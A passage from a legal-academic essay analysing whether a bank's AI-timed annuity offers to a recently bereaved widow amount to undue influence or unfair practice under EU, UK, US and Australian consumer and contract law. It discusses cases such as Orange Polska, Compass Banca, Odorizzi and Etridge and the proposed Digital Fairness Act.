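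Article 8 adds a test of effect. A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and so leads her to a transactional decision she would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is a hypothetical person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The test covers only commercial practices, which Max-EuP 2012's *Commercial Practices, Aggressive* describes as acts directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product. Message A, the notice about a survivor's pension that earns the bank nothing, may not be a commercial practice.

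Article 9 lists what a court or regulator must consider when deciding whether a trader has used undue influence, including threatening language and obstacles to cancelling a contract. Two other factors on the list bear directly on AI-timed outreach: the timing of the practice, and the trader's knowing exploitation of a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment" to influence her decision.

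That last factor comes close to describing message B, the annuity offer on the eighth day. It also avoids a problem with Noggle's account of manipulation, because the trader need not have caused the weakness. But the factors in Article 9 are only evidence of undue influence. The definition in Article 2(j) still requires pressure, and message B applies none in the ordinary sense. A lawyer for the widow could answer that the misfortune factor would add little if it counted only when the trader had also pressured her in some other way. On that view, a seller can apply pressure by choosing the week of a funeral. Neither of the main rulings by the EU's Court of Justice on this kind of selling was decided on the misfortune factor.

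### The courier at the door

Hacker and Kas (2019), in *European Union Litigation*, describe Orange Polska as the first judgment to explain aggressive practices in a case about undue influence. Orange Polska, a Polish telecoms company, let customers order a contract online. A courier then brought the documents to the customer's home and waited while the customer signed them, declaring that he had read and accepted the terms. The Polish consumer authority thought people could not study a contract properly in those conditions and ordered the company to stop. Two Polish courts sided with the company, and the Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice for guidance.

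The Court held in June 2019 that the procedure was not aggressive in itself. Customers who had a real opportunity to read the terms beforehand, for instance on the company's website, were still free to choose when they signed in front of a courier. The practice did not become aggressive merely because a customer had not seen the terms, or because the courier asked for a signature without giving the customer time to study the documents at leisure. The authority had to identify further conduct that put pressure on the customer, such as behaviour that made him uncomfortable and confused his thinking about the decision.

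The Court described undue influence as a "forced conditioning of the consumer's will" through a certain degree of pressure. For example, a courier might tell a customer that delaying signing would mean worse terms later, or would risk a contractual penalty or the suspension of the customer's service. He might also warn that a refusal could earn him a bad assessment from his employer.

Message C, with its 48-hour deadline, resembles the first example. The widow learns that she will lose the offer if she waits. Ordinary sales also have closing dates, so a deadline isn't always undue influence, but the bank combines this one with a remark that she is on her own now and sends both eight days after her husband's death. The timing, the misfortune and the deadline together make a good case that message C is aggressive. The bank can't defend itself just by showing that the deadline is real. The UCPD's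 list of practices that are always unfair includes false claims of limited availability, but a true claim still has to pass the general test.

Message B looks safer after Orange Polska, since the Court refused to treat a lack of time to think as pressure. But the ruling may not settle the matter. Orange Polska's customers had started the transaction themselves, and nothing suggested that the company had picked them at a bad time. The Court also had no reason to consider cases where a seller knows that the buyer's judgment is impaired.

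The ruling disappointed some consumer lawyers. *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019) calls it restrictive and criticizes the Court for not explaining how much pressure a consumer should be able to withstand. That omission matters for the widow, who might find it hard in the second week to ignore a polite letter that an ordinary customer would throw away. The Court's examples, however, all involve a courier saying something that would make almost anyone uneasy.

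### Selling a loan and insurance together

Compass Banca, an Italian lender, offered people an insurance policy when they took out personal loans. The policy covered events such as illness, which were unrelated to the loan but could affect the borrower's ability to repay it. Buying the policy was optional, but customers signed both contracts together. The Italian competition authority thought the bank had left borrowers believing they had to take the insurance, and fined it €4.7 million in 2019.

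Before the fine, Compass Banca had offered to let customers cancel the policy and to call them seven days after they signed to check that they still wanted it. The authority instead wanted customers to wait seven days after signing the loan before they signed the insurance contract, but the bank refused. With the wait before signing, customers who decided against the policy could avoid it by doing nothing, rather than having to act to get out of it.

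*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* advised the Court that selling a loan and unrelated insurance together was not inherently aggressive, because only the practices on the UCPD's blacklist are unfair in all circumstances and this one is not on it. Emiliou thought this held even if the presentation made customers believe that they had to buy both. The authority had to examine the practice in context and bore the burden of proof. In its judgment that November, the Court agreed that offering the two products together is not aggressive in all circumstances.

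The Opinion is more helpful to the widow on presentation. Emiliou argued that a trader can exert undue influence through how it frames an offer, and that framing deserves particular weight when the customer is under economic pressure or the product is complex. An annuity is complex, and if the bank put its offer in the same message as instructions for transferring her husband's account, she might think the annuity was part of the paperwork. That would bring message B much closer to the insurance sales that worried the Italian authority, even without a deadline or any mention of her loneliness.

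### The Commission's examples

In December 2021 the European Commission published guidance on applying the UCPD, including to companies that use personal data to target people. The guidance did not create new law, as the law firm Wiggin (2022) pointed out. According to the guidance, a trader who uses information about people's vulnerabilities for commercial purposes may exert undue influence.

In the first, a trader can tell that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events in their personal life, and uses this to show them emotional advertisements at a specific time. The Australian reported something very similar about Facebook in 2017. In the second, a lender targets someone with offers because it knows that a credit institution has banned them for failing to pay. In the third, a player has bought random content in video games, and a trader targets them with similar products because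 the player is especially likely to buy them.

In each example, the trader learns of a weakness and aims an offer at it, as the bank does in message B. None of the examples includes a threat, a deadline or an insistent salesman, but the Commission evidently thinks that aiming an offer at a known weakness can be undue influence. A regulator who wanted to act against message B would probably start here.

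But the guidance does not bind courts, and it says only that such practices could be aggressive, without explaining where the pressure comes from. A judge who followed Orange Polska closely might agree that the teenager's case is disgraceful and still ask what the advertisement did to force the teenager's will. The European Commission has said it will update the guidance later, and an explanation of the pressure would be a useful addition.

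### Is knowledge of a death a position of power?

A trader is most clearly in a position of power when it can do something unpleasant to the customer, such as cutting off her phone service or demanding repayment of a loan. The bank has some of this power over the widow, because it holds her money and will soon have to deal with her husband's accounts. She might well worry that turning down its annuity would make those dealings harder, even if nobody at the bank would do that.

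A florist who reads the death notices may know that a woman's husband has died, but it would be odd to say that this knowledge gives the florist power over her. If every informational advantage counted as power, almost any competent trader would have it, and requiring a position of power would exclude almost nobody.

But the bank has advantages that the florist lacks. It knows about the death without the customer realizing it, has records of how thousands of other bereaved customers responded, and controls when and through which channel the offer reaches her. Legal scholars including Natali Helberger call this combination digital asymmetry. It seems reasonable to treat it as a position of power, since the bank can use it to influence her decision in ways she can neither see nor match. The definition doesn't limit power to the ability to punish. Still, this is an argument about what the directive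 should mean, and Orange Polska does little to support or refute it.

Another question is when a bank counts as aware of a misfortune. Most of the customers flagged by the hypothetical detector had not recently lost a spouse, so a bank that writes to all of them can say that any given customer is probably not in mourning. It would be strange if this inaccuracy gave the bank a defence, because it knows that hundreds of the recipients are in mourning. A system with no category for bereavement is a harder case, since nobody at the bank may have noticed whom it selects.

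### Pressure that nobody notices

Whether message B can be undue influence depends mostly on the word "pressure". Hacker (2023), in *Manipulation by algorithms*, examines sales practices that use machine learning to find and exploit consumers' weaknesses. He reads "pressure" narrowly, arguing that consumers must consciously perceive it, since "one cannot be pressured without noticing it". On his reading, hidden manipulation is a kind of deception, not undue influence.

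Esposito and Ferreira, in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, defend a broader reading. They are concerned with what they call hyper-engaging dark patterns, meaning features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications that use data about people to keep them on a service for longer. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These designs exploit weaknesses that all people share, so they affect even the average consumer.
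2. They cause people to spend more time on the service than they otherwise would, which is a transactional decision in the broad sense that the Court of Justice has given the term.
3. They do this by impairing people's ability to decide, which is the effect that the definition of undue influence describes.
4. The designs are therefore undue influence, unless the word "pressure" excludes them.

They give several reasons why it shouldn't. Social scientists often use "pressure" for any manipulative practice. The directive says that pressure need not involve force, which suggests a broad concept. Its drafters also meant the directive to cover selling methods that didn't exist in 2005. People can also notice pressure without realising how it works on them. For example, a shopper who reads that only two rooms are left feels hurried but may not know that scarcity makes things seem more desirable.

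The hotel room example supports the broader reading for message C, where the widow can see the deadline without understanding why it affects her. Message B contains nothing she could experience as pressure, so the broader reading has to rely on the directive's purpose there, and it stretches the ordinary meaning of "pressure" a long way.

Esposito and Ferreira also point to the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. This comparison supports both sides. Legislators named manipulation explicitly in that act, which suggests that "pressure" in the older UCPD means something else. But they also exempted practices that the UCPD already covers, and they would have had less reason to add that exemption if they thought the UCPD didn't cover manipulation.

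The two readings also disagree less about intention than one might expect. Esposito and Ferreira argue that a trader's state of mind is irrelevant because the directive looks at practices and their effects. They quote the Orange Polska ruling, which refers to unfair conduct "the effect of which is to put pressure on the consumer". (Agence Europe's *Court clarifies notion of unfair commercial practice in contracts* reported that the trader must apply the pressure knowingly, but that word does not appear in the passage they quote.) They are right about the general test but go too far in saying that nothing in the directive refers to the trader's mental state, since the misfortune factor in Article 9 expressly requires awareness. A better version of their view is that a bank unaware of the death escapes only that factor, and a regulator can still rely on timing and anything else relevant. They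 argue convincingly that the list in Article 9 is not exhaustive, because in Orange Polska the Court considered discomfort and confusion, which are not on it.

If undue influence fails, a regulator can fall back on Article 5(2), the directive's general clause. It prohibits a practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, the average consumer's economic behaviour. This clause may work better against message B because it does not require pressure. The regulator could argue that a careful bank would check why annuities sell so well in the week of a funeral before letting a system trained on sales choose that week. The regulator would still have to prove that the timing distorts decisions, and the bank has the best data on that.

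### The teacher who had not slept

Britain has kept a version of the European test for undue influence in its consumer legislation, under provisions that have applied since April 2025, according to *Unfair commercial practices*. A plain-language guide for traders, *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*, explains undue influence as putting pressure on consumers and limiting their chance to make an informed decision. Britain also has the much older contract-law doctrine of undue influence, and American courts have developed their own versions of it.

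The American case most relevant to timing is Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District, which a California appeal court decided in 1966. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary-school teacher, in June 1964 on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime. According to his complaint, he had been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had gone about 40 hours without sleep, when the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. They said that they had his best interests at heart, that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he didn't resign at once. If he did, they would keep the matter quiet. He resigned. A court dismissed the criminal charges the next month, but the district refused to take him back.

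The trial court threw out his claim, but the appeal court, ruling on his allegations and not on proven facts, allowed him to pursue it on the ground of undue influence. It described undue influence as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment", and divided it into two parts: undue susceptibility in one person and excessive pressure by the other. A lack of full vigour from age, physical condition or emotional anguish can be enough to make someone susceptible, even if it is temporary and not severe, so a widow eight days after her husband's death would probably qualify.

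For the pressure, the court listed seven signs that tend to accompany what it called overpersuasion:

| Sign | Odorizzi | Message B | Message C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Completion in an unusual place | Yes, his apartment | No | No |
| Insistent demand to finish at once | Yes | No | Partly, within 48 hours |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | Yes | No | Weakly, she loses the offer |
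| Several persuaders against one person | Yes, two officials | No | No |
| No adviser on the weaker side | Yes | Possibly | Possibly |
| Statement that there is no time to consult an adviser | Yes | No | Not stated, but time is short |

No single sign is decisive, but the court said that persuasion may be excessive when several are present together. Message B has one fairly clear sign and perhaps another, which is unlikely to be enough. The case for undue influence is stronger for Message C, but that message is still much milder than two superiors in a sleepless man's living room threatening to ruin him. A court might well decide that it did not overcome the will of a woman who could close it and ring her daughter.

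The list also doesn't fit software well. One agent can answer every objection at any hour and try again another day, so a company doesn't need several persuaders. If the widow replied to message B and the agent kept her talking until she bought the annuity at three in the morning, most of the remaining signs could appear without anyone having planned them.

According to the court, a complaint of excessive pressure would have been extremely unlikely if the superintendent had waited a day or two, called Odorizzi into his office during business hours, explained the options and told him to take advice and think it over until the next day. The request to resign would have been the same. The court objected largely to when and how the officials made it. Message C differs from message D, the plain annuity offer at six months, in the same way.

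### Trust in an adviser

English law recognises undue influence through improper pressure too, but it also has a form that requires no pressure. The leading case is Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2), which the House of Lords decided in 2001. It joined eight appeals about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Several of the wives said their husbands had unduly influenced them and that the bank should not be able to enforce the security.

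The Lords explained that a claimant can raise an inference of undue influence by proving that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, typically over her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for explanation. The other party then has to produce evidence that she acted freely. The law presumes this trust in certain relationships, including those between solicitor and client, doctor and patient, and parent and young child, but not between husband and wife.

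An ordinary bank is not on that list. In National Westminster Bank v Morgan (1985), the Lords held that a bank manager who visited a couple at home to get a mortgage signed had not gone beyond the normal business relationship. The outcome was different in Lloyds Bank v Bundy (1974), where an elderly farmer had pledged his farmhouse to support his son's failing company. The bank knew he had long relied on it for advice. The Court of Appeal set the arrangement aside because the bank had not made sure that he got independent advice.

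These cases suggest that the widow's history with the bank matters more than the wording of message B. If the bank's agent has never written to her before, her relationship with the bank is only commercial. If it has spent a year sorting out her bills, warning her about fees and telling her which savings account to use, she may have come to rely on it much as Bundy relied on his bank. A court could find that she had placed her trust in the bank, which chose to deal with her through the agent, without deciding whether software can be a confidant. A friendly tone or the word "assistant" in the product's name would not be enough to establish that trust.

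She would still have to show that the purchase calls for explanation. If she put a fifth of her savings into an ordinary annuity, the loss of her husband's income would largely explain it. If she put in everything she had, eight days after his death and without consulting anyone, a court might require more explanation. The bank could respond by showing that an independent adviser had explained the annuity to her, but that might not be enough. The Lords noted in Etridge that a person can fully understand a transaction and still enter into it under someone else's influence.

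Etridge may also matter when the assistant belongs to someone other than the seller. In that case, the husbands had allegedly exerted the influence and the banks had benefited. The Lords held that a bank that knows a wife is guaranteeing her husband's debts must take reasonable steps to check that she understands what she is agreeing to. By analogy, if the widow's own personal agent talked her into the bank's annuity, a court might ask whether the bank had reason to suspect she was relying on an adviser with a stake in the sale. That would extend the doctrine considerably, since the Lords were concerned with people who guarantee another's debts and get nothing in return.

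### Unconscionable bargains

Undue influence is mainly about whether the weaker party made up her own mind. The related doctrine of unconscionability is more about whether the stronger party behaved so badly, or got such a good deal, that a court should refuse to enforce the contract. In the United States, a claimant usually has to show both a defect in the bargaining and unreasonably one-sided terms. Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture (1965) described this as a lack of meaningful choice combined with terms that unreasonably favour the other party.

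Messages B and C would both probably pass that test, because the annuity and its price are ordinary. The American doctrine therefore has roughly the same gap as Wertheimer's account of exploitation. Odorizzi's undue influence claim, however, did not depend on whether the terms of his resignation were unfair, and a widow who sued on the same ground would not have to show that she overpaid.

Australian courts put less weight on price. In Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio (1983), the High Court set aside a mortgage that an elderly couple with limited English had given to support their son's business. The court found that the couple were at a "special disadvantage" and that the bank had good reason to know it. Once a claimant shows both, the stronger party has to prove that the transaction was fair. Recent grief could plausibly count as a special disadvantage, although the bank might then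 defend message B by pointing to the ordinary price.

The High Court took a stricter view of knowledge in Kakavas v Crown Melbourne (2013). Harry Kakavas, who had lost about A$20.5 million at a casino, said that it had exploited his gambling problem by luring him back with gifts and travel. The court found that he could look after his own interests. It also held that the casino would be liable only if it knew of his disadvantage or deliberately avoided finding out, and that having reason to suspect it was not enough. A bank whose software had picked out widows without anybody noticing could likewise argue that it did not know. That would be harder to believe if someone at the bank had seen sales figures broken down by the date of the spouse's death and decided not to ask about them.

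## The average consumer and the vulnerable consumer

Under the UCPD, a practice is aggressive only if it is likely to impair the average consumer's freedom of choice, and a woman whose husband died eight days ago is not an average consumer. If a court judges message B, the annuity offer on the eighth day, by how an ordinary bank customer would react, the bank will almost certainly win, because an ordinary customer glances at a polite offer and deletes it. If the court considers how a recent widow would react, the bank might lose. Courts face the same choice when they decide whether a practice is misleading or breaches the directive's general clause, so most European cases about AI-timed outreach will depend on which consumer the court has in mind.

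### Liqueur and eggs

The Court of Justice developed the concept of the average consumer partly to stop governments from protecting shoppers too much. In the Cassis de Dijon case of 1979, Germany had barred a French blackcurrant liqueur because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The Court ruled against Germany, reasoning that a label could tell shoppers how strong the drink was. *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025) traces the average consumer to this preference for informing consumers over banning products.

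The usual definition of the average consumer comes from Gut Springenheide, a 1998 case about boxes of eggs. A German company advertised that its hens ate a six-grain feed, though the six grains made up only 60% of the feed. The Court told the German judges to consider what an average consumer would expect, meaning one who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The UCPD adopted this phrase in 2005 and added that courts should allow for social, cultural and linguistic factors.

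Judges decide for themselves how the average consumer would react to a practice, without calculating an actual average. According to *Definition of a Particularly Vulnerable Consumer Under Directive 2005/29/EC* (Ondrejová, 2025), this is a question of law, not one for expert witnesses. A Prague court held in 2015 that nobody can directly prove that a practice influenced the average consumer, because no such person exists. Judges have to infer the influence from the form of the practice, perhaps with evidence that it affected some real customers.

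The average-consumer standard works well enough for an egg box, because everybody sees the same box and the producer needs to know in advance what it may print. It also protects honest labels, since a practice isn't unfair merely because it misleads someone much more credulous than average. But lawyers have long complained that the standard shifts protection from weak consumers to attentive ones. Message B illustrates the complaint. If it harms anyone, it harms people at an unusually bad moment, and a judge who pictures an ordinary customer never considers them.

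### Messages aimed at a group

When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, Article 5(2) of the UCPD replaces the average consumer with the average member of that group. This applies to any group, not only vulnerable ones. A court would expect more of accountants reading an advertisement for tax software than of the general public, and less of ten-year-olds watching one for sweets.

Article 5(3) protects groups the trader may not have targeted. It applies if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly vulnerable to it because of infirmity, age or credulity, and if the trader could reasonably have foreseen this. The court then assesses the practice from the perspective of the average member of that group. As Ondrejová explains, the trader's intentions don't matter, and nobody has to show actual harm. The foreseeability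 condition protects a trader whose honest message confuses someone in a way that reasonable precautions would not have prevented.

Message B easily meets several of these conditions. It probably doesn't distort ordinary customers' decisions, so a claim under the ordinary test would fail, but Article 5(3) is meant for this situation. Ondrejová doubts that vulnerable groups are ever "clearly" identifiable, since nobody can say when old age begins. The bank would struggle to make that argument because its software identifies recent widows.

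Article 5(3) lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, and grief is hard to fit under any of them. Grief is not credulity, and ordinary grief isn't an infirmity. A regulator could rely on age, since most widows are old, but that would leave out a 35-year-old widow and misdescribe what is wrong with the message. The directive's preamble introduces the same list with "such as", and the European Commission's 2021 guidance accepts that vulnerability can depend on context. Ondrejová likewise counts acute distress among the situational causes of vulnerability. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and Article 5(3) itself omits "such as".

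The rule on targeted groups has no such list, which seems to make it a better route for a regulator, but the outcome depends on who counts as part of the group. The bank directed message B at customers who had recently lost a spouse, so a court can consider how the average bereaved customer would react. But the bank used software to select those customers, and the software makes mistakes. In the invented example from the first section, more than two thirds of the customers it flagged had not recently lost a spouse, so if the group is everyone who got the message, its average member is not bereaved.

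A court could avoid this result by defining the group as the people the bank was trying to reach. That works if someone at the bank decided to look for widows. If an optimiser scored each customer's likelihood of responding, nobody was trying to reach widows, and the regulator would have to go back to Article 5(3), which doesn't depend on the bank's aim.

The average-consumer test is harder to apply to personalised text, because an agent that chooses the day, the channel and the wording for each customer may send a message to only one person. Under the Commission's guidance, a court can judge a highly personalised practice from the perspective of the single person who received it. This test would be the most favourable to the widow. But traders could no longer know the standard in advance, which is the main advantage of the average-consumer test, and a court might be tempted to treat every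 regretted purchase as proof that the buyer was vulnerable. It would be better to judge the rule the bank uses to select people, days and wordings. The bank applies that rule to thousands of customers, so a court can assess its effect on a typical recipient even when each message is unique.

### How rational is the average consumer?

In November 2024, in Compass Banca, the Court of Justice ruled on how much rationality courts should assume in the average consumer. The case concerned an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside its loans. Italy's Council of State had asked whether courts should stop assuming homo economicus, the perfectly rational buyer of economic theory, and take account of research on people's mental shortcuts and how they respond to the way a seller presents a choice.

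*Who is the average consumer?* (2024) describes how the Court avoided these academic terms and examined the two halves of the usual definition. A reasonably well-informed consumer knows what anybody can be presumed to know, not the details of the particular transaction. A reasonably observant and circumspect consumer can still have biases. The Court cited earlier cases in which it had accepted that people pay more attention to some products than to others, can misunderstand accurate information if the trader emphasises part of it, and may not understand a technical offer.

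Judges may consider constraints on people's decisions, such as cognitive biases. But a practice that creates a risk of bias is unfair only if it is "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably observant and circumspect person.

Commentators disagree about how much this changed. Goanta, in *Personalized Consumer Vulnerability*, writes that the Court remade the average consumer by lowering the diligence the law expects. Hinrichs and De Hert call the ruling a very cautious adaptation. They welcome the explicit recognition of biases but think the threshold for proving distortion is rather high, and they expect courts in different countries to apply it differently. They also note that the Court did not respond to the Italian judges' suggestion that consumers need greater protection in modern markets. Poznański, in *The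 bounded rationality of the average consumer*, approves of taking biases into account but objects that the Court introduced a category of limitations on decision-making without explaining what belongs in it.

That vagueness could help the widow. Grief and lack of sleep aren't cognitive biases in the psychologists' sense, but they can limit someone's ability to decide. The Court also mentioned that people who apply for loans are normally in need, that the contracts were complex, that the two offers were made together and that customers had little time. A recent widow is often in need too, and an annuity is complex. Message B doesn't combine two offers or rush her, though the 48-hour deadline in message C comes close to the time pressure the Court described. These remarks suggest that a court can consider a buyer's circumstances without first classifying her as vulnerable.

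Distortion is harder for a regulator to prove. *Who is the average consumer?* warns against making the test purely empirical, because deciding how careful people should have to be partly means deciding how much protection they deserve. That seems right, but a regulator still needs facts to prove distortion. The Prague court reasonably said that nobody could directly prove an advertisement's influence on a hypothetical person, but a bank that measures uplift has evidence of its messages' influence on real people.

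### Vulnerability as a relationship

In *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy* (2022), Natali Helberger and colleagues argue that vulnerability online comes mostly from a person's relationship with the seller, rather than from traits such as infirmity, age and credulity. The seller holds data about the consumer, designs the place where she makes her choices and can keep adjusting what she sees until she responds. Education and care give her little protection against this, so Helberger and colleagues regard digital vulnerability as universal. On their account, the widow was already vulnerable to her bank while her husband was alive, and his death gave the bank an opportunity to exploit that vulnerability. In a policy brief on the DFA, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) similarly blame manipulative design on the incentives of businesses that profit from engagement and on "structural asymmetries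 of power and information".

Daniella DiPaola and Ryan Calo's *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* (2024) uses a similar concept, but one that covers interference in people's social lives as well as in their decisions. This broader concept suits agents that hold conversations. If the bank's agent has chatted with the widow every evening since the funeral, she may find it awkward to turn down its annuity, as she would not if the offer had come by letter.

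Treating vulnerability as a relationship would make cases easier to prove. A regulator wouldn't have to investigate the widow's state of mind, because the bank's data and its control of the app would be enough to put her in a weak position. In a 2021 report for BEUC, the European consumer organisation, Helberger and other scholars proposed going further by making traders prove that their data-driven practices are fair.

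Goanta argues in reply that if anyone can be vulnerable online, the category is useless, and that children and people with addictions will always need protection as groups. She also thinks that businesses can't know how to comply if their duties vary from one customer to the next, and that profiling is too inaccurate to justify legal consequences for individuals. A post on Transformative Private Law, a legal blog, points out that the EU's AI Act mentions vulnerability 25 times with little overall logic. It warns that the word could become a slogan unless lawmakers distinguish degrees of vulnerability and explain who deserves special protection and why. A second post on the blog criticises the idea that anyone can be vulnerable as too timid, because it would give consumers more autonomy but leave the market's underlying structure unchanged.

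The critics are right about a law that gives special protection to everyone who is vulnerable in Helberger's sense, because it would just be the general law under another name. Their case against rules for particular situations is weaker. Everyone can fall ill, but hospitals can still tell patients from visitors. A law could use the relationship between seller and consumer to decide which sellers need special rules, and events such as a death to decide when those rules apply. Goanta's point about accuracy also carries less weight in the widow's case, because a bank that trusts an inference enough to base a sales pitch on it can't reasonably call that inference too unreliable to create a duty. Goanta's worry about certainty is more serious, particularly for conditions like loneliness that have no clear beginning or end.

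### The Digital Fairness Act's new wording

The DFA would rewrite the list of vulnerabilities in Article 5(3). According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the new list replaces infirmity with disability, keeps age and credulity, and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The drafters took the added wording from the factors courts already consider when assessing undue influence.

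At present, a misfortune counts only as evidence of undue influence, and only if the trader knows about it. If the phrase were moved to Article 5(3), a misfortune would help determine whose reaction the court considers, including in cases about misleading practices and the general clause. The trader would not have to know of the misfortune, so long as it could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability. A bank whose optimiser picked out widows without anyone noticing could truthfully say it was unaware, but it would have more trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen this, because a system rewarded for sales will predictably find people in trouble if they buy more.

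Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the new wording clarifies existing law or expands it. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes it as a clarification of how lawyers had already come to interpret the UCPD, with vulnerability arising from personal circumstances as well as from categories such as age. The European Commission also presents the general clause as carried over from the directive. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, considers the wording an expansion. In its *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a CCIA policy manager calls the definition "vague, dynamic, and subjective", and the association warns that it would cover addictions and financial distress.

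Consumer and digital-rights groups had wanted more fundamental change. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for updating the core concepts of consumer law. *A fair digital future at risk*, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights organisations, called the average consumer an outdated idea that doesn't reflect how people deal with systems that adapt to them. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, writes that situations such as financial pressure, exhaustion, emotional distress and loneliness can change how a person responds to a seller. She discusses the DFA's treatment of them under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". The complaint has some basis, because under the new wording a circumstance must both be grave and impair the person's judgment.

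CCIA's main objection is about privacy. CCIA's *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) reports on a discussion it held in Brussels that September, at which participants warned that companies would have to collect or infer more about people to identify who was vulnerable. This is a reasonable worry for an online shoe shop that doesn't know which customers are widows, but it is much less persuasive for AI-timed outreach, where the company has already made the inference and is using it to sell. The privacy problem is hardest when an optimiser has no category for bereavement, because the bank can't find out whether it disproportionately targets widows without checking which customers are widows. But the bank could periodically audit a sample of customers instead of monitoring everyone.

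Of the four situations that Domínguez de Olazábal mentions, distress after a death fits the new wording best. A death is plainly a specific misfortune, and most judges will readily believe that it can impair a survivor's judgment. The bank could still cite Compass Banca to insist on proof, and argue that the research on ordinary grief doesn't provide it.

Debt is less simple than CCIA assumes. A sudden layoff is a misfortune, and long-term poverty is at least a circumstance, but neither necessarily impairs judgment. In the payday study described earlier, people short of cash reasoned as well as people who had just been paid. Someone who knows that a loan is expensive and takes it because her rent is due tomorrow may be thinking clearly. The new wording could therefore leave out the borrowers whom lenders can exploit most easily.

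Exhaustion is a matter of degree. Donald Odorizzi, the teacher who resigned after about 40 hours without sleep, would presumably count as vulnerable, while someone who is tired on a Friday evening would not. Parents of a newborn fall somewhere in between. Loneliness will probably be the hardest to classify, since it often lasts for years and a lonely person's judgment may be excellent. Loneliness could still be why someone keeps talking to a sales agent.

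### American and British wording

Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers how a claim would affect a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If a seller directs the claim mainly at a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group instead. The statement gives the example of a company selling a supposed cure to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated promises. The FTC would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know.

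Message B would therefore be judged by its effect on a reasonable recent widow, whether or not grief counts as an infirmity. But the statement covers deception, and message B contains nothing false. The FTC would instead have to show that the practice was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. A widow can in principle avoid the injury by ignoring the message, so the FTC would have to argue that the timing made it unreasonably hard to ignore.

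Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has broader wording than the DFA. It recognises that people can be vulnerable because of their age, physical or mental health, credulity or circumstances. The circumstances don't have to be grave or impair anyone's judgment, so a clear-headed borrower whose rent is due tomorrow could qualify. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, compares the British definition with the EU's plans and, in discussing those plans, gives grief and financial stress as examples of temporary vulnerability.

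The British wording is also more exposed to Goanta's objection, because everybody is always in some circumstances. It remains workable because a court must connect the circumstances to the particular practice, and the trader must have been able to foresee the effect. A husband's recent death makes a widow more vulnerable to an offer about her future income than to an advertisement for garden furniture. Of the European, American and British rules, the British one seems most likely to protect her from message B, since it clearly covers her situation and doesn't require a false statement.

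### The average widow doesn't buy

Suppose a regulator persuades a court to apply the test to the average recent widow. In the invented experiment from earlier, 40 out of 1,000 widows bought the annuity on the eighth day and 25 out of 1,000 at six months, so the average widow bought nothing on either date. A court that took the test literally would conclude that message B did not change her decision. It would conclude the same about almost any other sales message, since few persuade even a tenth of the people who receive them.

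Looking only at the buyers doesn't solve this, because the date made no difference to most of them either. The FTC's test for deception is easier to meet, because a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. But the date accounted for only 15 sales per 1,000 widows, which is a small minority.

The UCPD's definition of material distortion offers a solution. A practice distorts a consumer's behaviour if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision and so causes her to make a decision she would not have made otherwise. Researchers can measure this ability even in widows who buy nothing, for instance by asking them to choose the better of two annuity quotes. Suppose that 80% choose correctly six months after being widowed, but only 50% do so in the second week, no better than guessing. The typical widow would then be unable to judge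 the offer in message B on the day it arrived, whether or not she accepted it.

The bank could argue that grief, not its message, impaired her ability to decide. Noggle's account of manipulation faces the same difficulty. But if the bank were right, Article 5(3) would apply to almost nothing, because it protects people who are vulnerable through age or infirmity, which advertisements don't cause. The provision makes sense only if a trader can distort someone's decision by exploiting a weakness she already has.

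Such a test could also favour the bank. If 78% of widows chose the better quote in the second week, compared with 80% at six months, the regulator would have little evidence that the typical widow's judgment was impaired. The extra early sales might have come from women who needed an income sooner.

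## Rules that forbid contact for a time after a misfortune

A legislature could avoid most arguments about a recipient's state of mind by forbidding sales messages for a fixed time after a death. To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to know when a widow's husband died and when the bank wrote to her, but not how clearly she was thinking. Florida adopted a similar rule for lawyers in 1990, because some lawyers look for clients among people who have just been hurt. The US Supreme Court's decisions about these lawyers show what evidence can justify a waiting period and how broadly it can apply.

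### A lawyer at the bedside

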